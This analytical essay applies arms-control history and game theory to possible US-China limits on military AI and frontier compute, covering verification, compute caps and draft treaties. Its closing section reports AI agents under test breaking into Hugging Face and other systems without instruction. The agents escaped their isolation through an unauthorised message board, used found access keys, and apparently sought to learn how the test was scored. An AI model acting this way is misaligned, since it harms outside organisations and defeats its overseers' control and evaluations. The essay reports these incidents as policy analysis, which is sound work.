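In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the broadest survey of attempts to limit weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a limit needs to be both desirable and feasible. Whether it is desirable depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. States gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful.

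A limit between rivals is feasible when states agree on a clear line, can keep to it, can see whether others do, and don't need too many countries to sign.

The submarine rules failed on the second of these. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the rules required, lost its main protection, and it had no room for the ship's crew. In the First World War, Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine clearly chasing them. By 1939, even an unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position to the British navy. A German captain who obeyed the rules was therefore likely to lose his boat, and no inspection system could have changed that.

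Complete bans are clearer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and Scharre and Lamberth find that they usually hold better in war. Draft rules on air warfare from 1923, for example, allowed bombing of towns near the front if the concentration of troops there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians, a judgement two enemies were unlikely to make in the same way. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty avoided this problem by putting its exceptions in the definition of the weapon. Members promise never to use cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but the definition let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges.

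The superpowers' missile treaties were complicated and still worked. Scharre and Lamberth point out that they applied in peacetime and needed only two parties. Agreements are harder to keep when they need more parties. If each necessary state independently had a 90% chance of staying, two states would both stay 81% of the time, but all of five would stay only 59% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, and one departure tends to cause others, as happened when the Baltic states and their neighbours left the landmine ban. Third countries also helped to end the ABM and INF treaties.

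Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. The Australia Group's voluntary export rules have worked reasonably well, while states have broken binding treaties in most major wars.

An appendix to the survey lists more than forty attempts since antiquity and rates only six as outright failures. This is generous, since it counts the BWC as generally successful despite the Soviet programme, and the limits on missile launchers as successful despite multiple warheads. The theory is also hard to refute, because with so many factors and no fixed weights it can explain almost any result afterwards. It is therefore more useful as a checklist for negotiators than for predicting what they will achieve.

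### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

Game theory shows more exactly why checking matters. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this history, mutual restraint gives each side 3 points, mutual racing gives each side 1, and racing alone gives the racer 5. Suppose the rivals play every year instead of once, and each starts with restraint but races permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated.

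Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it falls if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose also that cheating goes unseen for *L* rounds. The cheat then collects 5 for *L* rounds and 1 in every round after that, while an honest state collects 3 throughout. Adding up the weighted payoffs, honesty is at least as good if

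3/(1 − *d*) ≥ [5(1 − *d*^*L*) + *d*^*L*]/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d*^*L* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If cheating pays 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 5 | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The more a government can gain by cheating, the faster its rivals must be able to catch it. With a *d* of 0.9 and a payoff of 5 for cheating, a government would stay honest even if cheating took six rounds to discover. With a payoff of 9, it would cheat unless its rival could catch it within two rounds. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so a cheat would have gained almost nothing before its rivals noticed. The Soviet germ programme, however, ran for fourteen years after the BWC took effect before a defector revealed its scale.

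The figure of 9 understates the damage from a decisive advantage, because the calculation still assumes that the cheat's payoff falls back to 1 once its rival finds out. Call the payoff after discovery *p*. The condition for staying honest is then *d*^*L* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *p*). If *p* is 2, the right-hand side is 0.67. If *p* reaches 3, it is 1, and a government that discounts the future at all would cheat even if it could go undetected for only one round. It would keep so much of its lead that discovery would hardly hurt it. Verification would therefore have to catch the cheat before its lead became irreversible.

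Racing forever is also a stable outcome of the game, whatever the value of *d*, so the game does not explain how two rivals who are already racing agree to stop, or on what terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to describe how both sides gain from a deal but each wants the version that is best for itself. Japan and the United States argued over whether to limit Japan's fleet to 60% or 70% of the American tonnage, although either figure would have spared them a building race.

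In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that agreements have succeeded when they served several purposes at once. Supporters of the ABM Treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a way to make nuclear war less likely, or a means of gaining an advantage over Moscow. A model that assigns each country a single payoff cannot represent a government whose officials want the same treaty for different reasons.

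Real governments also seldom respond to a first violation by racing forever. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting test data, and broke the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed as a result, and the two sides negotiated the INF Treaty while the radar dispute was still open. This tolerance can be sensible. In the game with a *d* of 0.9, if each round carried a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm that ended the deal forever, the deal would lose about half its advantage over racing. But a rival that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply.

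A more basic condition is that both rivals must prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Inspections will not make a government comply if it would rather race, which fairly describes Japan by 1934. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order while China and Russia want to overturn it. But Soviet leaders also wanted a different world order and still signed SALT I, so rivals do not need the same aims to agree on limits.

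### Why inspection is so hard to accept

In practice, governments choose how long it takes to discover cheating when they decide how much to show each other, though the repeated game treats that time as fixed. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this choice is the main obstacle to arms control, because an inspection that proves a state is keeping its word can also reveal its weaknesses to its enemy.

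In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, a secret programme may produce a working weapon, and the watching state may notice the programme. If these chances are 10% and 50%, the programme has a 55% chance of coming to light in that period, either because the other state spots it or because the weapon is ready. The first state will keep the deal if it would lose more from discovery than it would gain from the weapon. The deal therefore needs a minimum level of openness, which is higher if the state can arm quickly or if the weapon would change the balance of power.

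There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. An online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

For example, the interwar powers could limit battleships because they didn't have to let inspectors in. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which needed inspectors because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 British Admiralty paper that opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain worried that if inspections revealed how few permitted weapons it had, France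 would stop believing British promises to defend it.

The same problem had much worse consequences for Iraq. Its Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who searched its buildings could learn how to overthrow him. The United States was trying to do that, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to the most sensitive sites. The United States took this as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

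Better inspection methods can make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the first round of INF talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The later American plan covered one Soviet missile plant and used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones.

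The paper claims that without this conflict between openness and security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have with no agreement. This matches the repeated game, where the temptation to cheat stops mattering if cheating is discovered immediately. But the claim assumes that the honest state has lost no ability to respond. A country that has closed its factories and dismissed its weapons scientists will react more slowly than one that kept them, even if it learns of the cheating the same day.

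The historical evidence has a weakness too, because it relies on how severe officials thought the security risk was. A government that does not want a deal will usually find the risk severe. Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, but they did so under Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement. It is therefore hard to tell how much the change in perceived risk mattered and how much the change of leader did.

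### Technologies that look alike and are everywhere

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this problem worst, classifying 24 weapons technologies by two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much checking an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more secrets inspectors will see.

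| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits possible with little or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: limits possible with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern space technology: a "dead zone" |

States managed to inspect nuclear technology even though it was a hard case. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so nobody can check its purpose from a distance. But nuclear technology is usually isolated from the rest of the armed forces. When West Germany discussed nuclear inspections with the United States in 1967, it worried about Soviet industrial espionage but raised no concerns about military secrets outside its nuclear programme.

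As space technology developed, its military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and companies depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which Washington regarded as a civilian craft. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could expose sensitive information.

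Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the mid-1960s, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Vaynman's two papers explain the change differently. She and Coe credit better spy satellites. She and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while it still launched space rockets from large, well-known pads. Both changes probably helped, since satellite photographs are of little use if missile sites look the same as space launch sites.

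The dead zone contains only five of the 24 technologies, and one of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, the BWC. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that verification problems this severe would prevent agreement, but states did agree. They still count the BWC in their favour because it was so hard to verify. That reasonably explains why the Soviet Union could cheat, but if a treaty and the lack of one both support the theory, the theory is difficult to test. The safer conclusion is that rivals may still sign a ban in the dead zone if they think they are giving up little, but neither will be able to rely on it.

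### Whether a disaster has to come first

Hinton expected rules on battle robots only after very nasty things had happened, as with gas. Several agreements in the table fit this pattern, including the Geneva Protocol and the landmine treaty. But states banned germ weapons and blinding lasers without a prior disaster. Lamberth and Scharre give further examples in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, citing bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, military bases in Antarctica and on the moon, and manipulation of the environment as a weapon.

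States gave up little under most of these early bans. In the seabed talks, the Soviet Union wanted to remove all military equipment from the ocean floor, but the United States insisted on keeping the sensors it used to track submarines. The 1971 treaty therefore banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. States seem able to act before a disaster if they are not yet relying on the weapon.

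Disasters have also failed to produce limits. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1938, after bombing raids on cities in several wars, the League of Nations unanimously condemned air attacks on civilians, but within a few years the great powers were bombing each other's cities.

A disaster can show governments how useful a weapon is. In 1915 German commanders could still hope that gas would break the deadlock. By 1939 every general staff knew that gas had caused terrible suffering in the First World War without deciding it. That experience made gas both more horrible and less attractive. If a disaster also proved a weapon decisive, governments would probably rush to build it.

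Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, argues that law should not wait for a catastrophe. But early rules often aim at the wrong thing. In 1899 delegates banned gas shells but did not think of gas released from cylinders, and in 1907 they assumed that a defended city could protect itself from bombers. The laser protocol partly avoided this problem by banning weapons designed to blind people rather than setting a power limit, which engineers could have worked around.

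### Whether states ban only useless weapons

The claim that states ban only useless weapons is closer to the truth but too simple. States have also limited useful weapons, such as missiles and battleships, though mostly by capping them rather than banning them. The INF Treaty did ban a class of missiles that both superpowers valued, but they kept other missiles at sea and on aircraft that could hit many of the same targets. Gas, which is also banned, could still be useful, if only because the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks.

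In 1899, states banned the use in war of expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body. Armies have mostly kept to the ban, even though police forces and hunters still prefer these bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through it and hit someone else. Trabucco notes that colonial powers claimed the ban applied only to wars between European nations, so it was weaker at first than its later record suggests.

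The sceptics are mostly right about weapons at the centre of military power. Trabucco concludes that attempts to ban such weapons usually collapse. The papacy condemned the crossbow in 1139, and by the end of the century armies used it widely. Japan, the most striking exception, almost gave up firearms for 250 years after 1607. Its rulers brought the gunsmiths together in one city and paid them whether or not they made guns. But Japan had no serious foreign enemy in that period, so this is not a case of restraint between rivals. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 and lifted the restriction twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

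It is more accurate to say that rivals ban weapons they think they can replace than that they ban useless ones. Nuclear weapons let the United States give up germ weapons, and ordinary bombs did most of what gas could do. Neither superpower found a substitute for nuclear weapons. A weapon that nobody has developed for thirty years may look useless partly because it was banned. Parts of the Pentagon wanted both germ weapons and small laser weapons before the bans.

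### Attempts that never became treaties

Thirteen of the fifteen attempts in the table produced a treaty, but rivals agree far less often than that suggests. Failed talks are easier to forget than treaties, which leave texts, anniversaries and organisations behind. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen different years between 1874 and 1938, and many of those meetings achieved nothing. Many other limits never reached negotiations because officials knew that a rival would refuse.

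This bias affects explanations as well as success rates. Someone who studies only treaties will find that nearly all of them dealt with verification somehow and may conclude that it is usually a solvable problem, because they miss the failures, where it was not solved. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by starting from a list of technologies instead of treaties. They also leave out technologies such as microprocessors that are not weapons in themselves. No agreement limits those, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. But even this method cannot show whether a technology has no treaty because it is hard to inspect or because nobody seriously wanted one.

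Counting treaties can also miss cases where rivals held back without one. Vaynman and Volpe treat the anti-satellite talks as a failure because they produced no agreement. Scharre and Lamberth list anti-satellite weapons as a success because both superpowers cancelled their programmes in the 1980s and did not deploy the weapons widely. Both descriptions are accurate. Each government wanted to protect its own satellites, so each had a reason to hold back even though neither could have proved its restraint to the other.

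## Which conditions AI meets between the United States and China

The United States and China could try to limit what their armed forces do with AI, for example by requiring a person to approve every air strike. They could also try to limit how powerful a model anyone in either country may build, for example by capping training compute. The two kinds of limit need separate treatment because the governments would have to give up different things and inspectors would have to look in different places.

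### What each side would give up

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has shown most clearly so far how valuable AI is to armed forces choosing targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. The system's appeal was clearly its speed, although an officer may have had longer than 86 seconds for each target because teams work in parallel.

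One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Dario Amodei, whose company's Claude model reportedly ran inside Maven, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If that is right, the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement would have permitted the strike. A rule with a real chance of preventing it would have had to make officers spend longer on each target, which would have removed much of Maven's value.

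The military case for AI weapons goes beyond targeting. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, blames the American failure in Iran on a shortage of AI-enabled drones. He argues that people cannot direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react fast enough to a mass attack. In Ukraine, drones now cause 70–80% of Russian casualties, and Ukraine counted about 180,000 Russian targets hit in May 2026. People steer many of these drones, so the figures overstate what autonomy has achieved. Even so, generals who have seen the figures will not want to give up the chance to make drones more autonomous.

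A limit on frontier models would weaken armies less at first, because they could keep Maven and everything else they already use. It would mainly affect the economy and future weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want such a limit. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that their draft treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, a kind of loss that countries did not have to weigh when they banned nerve gas.

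### Why a ban by purpose works badly for general models

The CWC bans chemicals by purpose, which works fairly well because purposes leave physical traces. For example, a factory that holds fifty tonnes of a mustard-gas ingredient for lawful use should have customers who make ink. A general AI model leaves few such traces, since people can use the same file to tutor a child, plan a supply route or find security flaws in a bank's software.

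This is a smaller problem for rules on military use, because they can ban a specific act, such as letting software choose whom to attack. The Geneva Protocol likewise banned the use of gas but not stockpiling it. Under such a rule, an army could use the same model for payroll and logistics, and would break the rule only if the model picked a target alone. Violations would be hard to prove, but both sides would know what they had promised.

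Purpose is the wrong test for frontier AI, because someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence has as much reason to fear one built to cure cancer as one built to win wars. Treaty proposals therefore use quantities, mostly of compute, and in that respect they resemble the CWC's schedules. But the CWC also has a general ban that applies beyond its schedules, and a simple compute cap does not. If the limit is 10^24 operations, a dangerous model trained with 9×10^23 is legal.

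Scher and colleagues try to fill this gap by also proposing a ban on research that moves AI towards superintelligence or would make compliance with the treaty harder to check. That is logical, but the negotiators of the Geneva Protocol and the BWC avoided restricting research. An idea for training a model more efficiently may fit on a few pages, and the researcher who has it may be trying to make a translation service cheaper.

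### Two leaders and everyone else

Frontier AI has one clear advantage over most earlier cases, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two governments would therefore give them some time, which they would have to use to bring in other states. The draft relies on offers of security and access to AI for states that join, and on export controls and sanctions against those that do not. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project themselves.

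Open models weaken this advantage. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. No treaty could recall the copies already downloaded, and training one further costs a developer much less than building a model from scratch. Theft could also weaken the advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect their models from a foreign state, so China might take much of the American lead overnight. Counting the chips that China uses for training would not reveal the theft.

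An agreement between only the United States and China would achieve much less on the battlefield. Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, and Ferguson reports estimates of 8–15 million for Chinese manufacturers. Ukraine's and Russia's armies have the most practice in drone warfare. Ferguson adds that drone designs, explosives, processors and open models are already widespread and easy to hide. A rule between Washington and Beijing on autonomous drones would therefore not bind most of the people using them. The two countries could still make useful promises to each other, for instance on nuclear command or attacks on satellites.

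### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Most ideas for verifying a limit on frontier AI begin with hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. These requirements make a training run, like a battleship, harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from RAND, sets out the most detailed verification scheme. Inspectors would check that each data centre did what its owner declared and that no large centre or collection of chips had gone undeclared. The paper proposes six "layers" of checks, each meant to work even if others fail.

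| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | A government may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | A device copies the traffic between chips and compares it with the declaration | Strong versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use shows whether the declared work adds up | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
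| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations and receive protection | Depends on how loyal the staff are to the project |
| Interviews | Inspectors question engineers and look for contradictions | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Hard to prove to anyone else |

Suppose a Chinese company declares that it trained a model with 5×10^23 operations. Inspectors could take a sealed record of the run and repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a small computer that both governments guard. If the repeated parts matched the record, the declared run was probably real. Inspectors would then compare the power meter readings with the declared total to see whether the building had also done other work. They could do all this without taking the model, which matters because a government will refuse inspections that give its rival the technology the treaty covers. Intelligence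 agencies would look for a second building that the company had not mentioned.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are available now, but their record is mixed. The Soviet germ programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet its scale stayed hidden for years.

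Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and came to a similar conclusion. Some already work. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips, and software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy. But that figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Because no device can completely prevent tampering, he thinks inspectors could settle for hardware that reveals it, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.

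Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, identify a verification problem that better chips would not solve. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a legal SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and both sides accepted the physics. No comparable measurement would convince every expert that a model is safe, or that a drone's software will wait for a human order. Verification looks more promising for limits on frontier training than for rules on military use, because compute can be counted. A drone needs only a small chip, and its software can be changed after an inspection.

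### A draft treaty and its debts to the chemical weapons ban

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues turns these ideas into rules. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

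Several parts of the draft have counterparts in the CWC. Owners must report their chips, higher quantities bring stricter duties, and inspectors can make challenge inspections at suspected sites. The agreement would also start in stages, as the destruction of chemical weapons did. It even has an Executive Council, though this one would begin with two members, the United States and China, where the OPCW's has 41. (An earlier proposal for a "pause button" on AI training, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, names the CWC openly as one of its models.)

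The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed treaty's maximum, and leading models have used far more. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The two thresholds also leave a gap. If an H100 does about 5×10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them pass 10^22 in roughly two weeks, so a group could break the approval rule on hardware it may legally keep out of inspectors' sight. The same 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24. The more important limit is therefore safer, but only as long as 10^24 operations are too few to build something dangerous.

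### How quickly a compute cap wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes *C* operations today, training an equally capable one would take *C*/6^*t* operations *t* years from now. The last column below shows how many H100s could complete that training in 100 days, again at 5×10^14 operations a second.

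| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 23,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | about 3,900 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | about 640 |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | about 110 |

Baker and colleagues' scheme is designed to detect thousands of chips running for months, so by the second year this project would be too small for it to detect. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations would remain effective for longer, about two years and seven months. After that, a developer could stay under the ceiling and still train a model that takes 10^26 operations today. Ansari's counters would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, so on these numbers they would arrive too late to detect the runs they were meant for.

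The table probably exaggerates the danger from small projects. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A group hiding a few hundred chips might therefore gain much less than sixfold a year. A treaty that restricted research and large experiments should also slow progress. But AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so sixfold could be an underestimate.

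In December 2026 Anthropic provided evidence that the starting point is lower than outsiders had thought. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in a post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had already left the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

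Supporters of compute treaties noticed the disclosure at once. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most of the proposed agreements. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26, which is still a very large run. Nesov is right to separate dangerous models from the rest. A treaty can still work when most models need little compute, provided the dangerous ones need a lot. It would have to work quickly, though, because the compute needed for dangerous models will soon fall.

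### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulation since June, even though the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it trains efficiently. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in about fifteen months. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. A national regulator could do that, but rival countries would have to negotiate every revision, and the country with the more efficient engineers would have a reason to hide their efficiency.

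In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits on pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his plan, under which laboratories would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

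But pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had the better loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. The missile negotiators of 1972 made the same mistake when they limited launchers but not warheads.

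Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does by itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide up their compute and having outside evaluators inside the companies check the figures. This combination would be much harder to game than a single number, but it requires the kind of access that states find hardest to grant. Admitting Chinese government inspectors to Anthropic would be harder than admitting American evaluators with the same access.

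Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), propose limiting the share of its compute a company may spend on making models more capable. In their illustration that share falls from 64% to 19%, with most of the difference going to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They see that year as time to negotiate something more durable. In a longer version of the same title (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they concede that ordinary auditing would not withstand companies determined to cheat, and suggest extra checks that could keep the error to about 6%. Because data centres would keep running at full capacity, the limit would cost companies less revenue than a halt, but a company that cheated could switch back to research within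 days.

### How a belief in decisive advantage could wreck an agreement

If the United States and China believe that the first country to build a superintelligence wins for good, the repeated game described in the previous section no longer rewards honesty, even if that belief is false. Each government would have to ask what the other might be hiding, and would see a request for secrecy at a military site as a possible attempt to win.

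Even people who want to slow down hold a version of this belief. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in three steps, starting with outside evaluators and ending with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei wants to work with China on safety while keeping the chip controls, a combination that already makes Beijing suspicious.

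Parrack thinks Americans can worry less because of their advantage in AI compute, which he puts at about nine to one and considers more important than the few months by which American models lead. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. He calculates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, since doubling the chips less than doubles the pace of research. The United States could therefore slow its research to China's pace, which would take only part of American compute, and use the rest for safety or for running more AI.

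This is a good answer to Americans who think any delay would give China the lead, but it is a poor basis for a treaty because one of Parrack's options has the United States *extend* its lead while pacing. China could react as Japan's nationalists did to the 5:5:3 ratio. Chinese supporters of a treaty could argue, much as Japan's Treaty Faction did, that a country with a ninth of its rival's compute has more to fear from an unlimited race than from a cap.

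Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If the threat were credible, no state could expect to win by racing, which would ease Ash's worry that an honest state would have nothing left to retaliate with. But sabotage depends on finding the project in time, so it requires much of the same knowledge as inspection. A false alarm could also lead a state to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

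### Fear of losing control as a reason to agree

The same prospect of superintelligence can also support an agreement, because fear of losing control of it can turn the race into the stag hunt described in the first section. This requires each government to fear losing control of its own project. A government that thinks only its rival is careless will want inspections of the rival but not of itself.

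Scher and colleagues base their case on this fear. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also doubt that anyone will learn to control a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Readers who think the danger is much lower, or who trust companies to solve the problem as they go, will find the treaty too burdensome. Inspections cannot settle this dispute, because it is mostly about the size of the risk.

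Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, judges conditions for AI less favourable than those for successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, and cites the rapid growth of drone warfare in Ukraine as an example of competition overwhelming diplomacy. That comparison seems right for weapons. His broader conclusion, that AI development is a structural tragedy, holds only if each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dasdan states this condition, but people who fear losing control of AI deny that it holds.

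Ferguson calls the proposals for an AI treaty well meant but unwise. He argues that they need universal compliance, but that reliable verification is "nearly impossible" because people can hide or falsify software and training data. He is probably right about drones, but he underrates how much hardware the largest frontier training runs still need. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by a few years would also be worth something even if some states stayed out. However, Kaplan's figures support Ferguson's case, and each further gain in efficiency will strengthen it.

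### Whether the July 2026 break-in can serve as a warning

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being told to. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

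It was the worst of a series of incidents. Parrack lists others in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and collected American census data with access keys they had found online. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

After the break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed calls for a slower pace. Amodei also wanted to slow down and gave the break-in as one of his two reasons. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, but neither accepted a limit on its developers.

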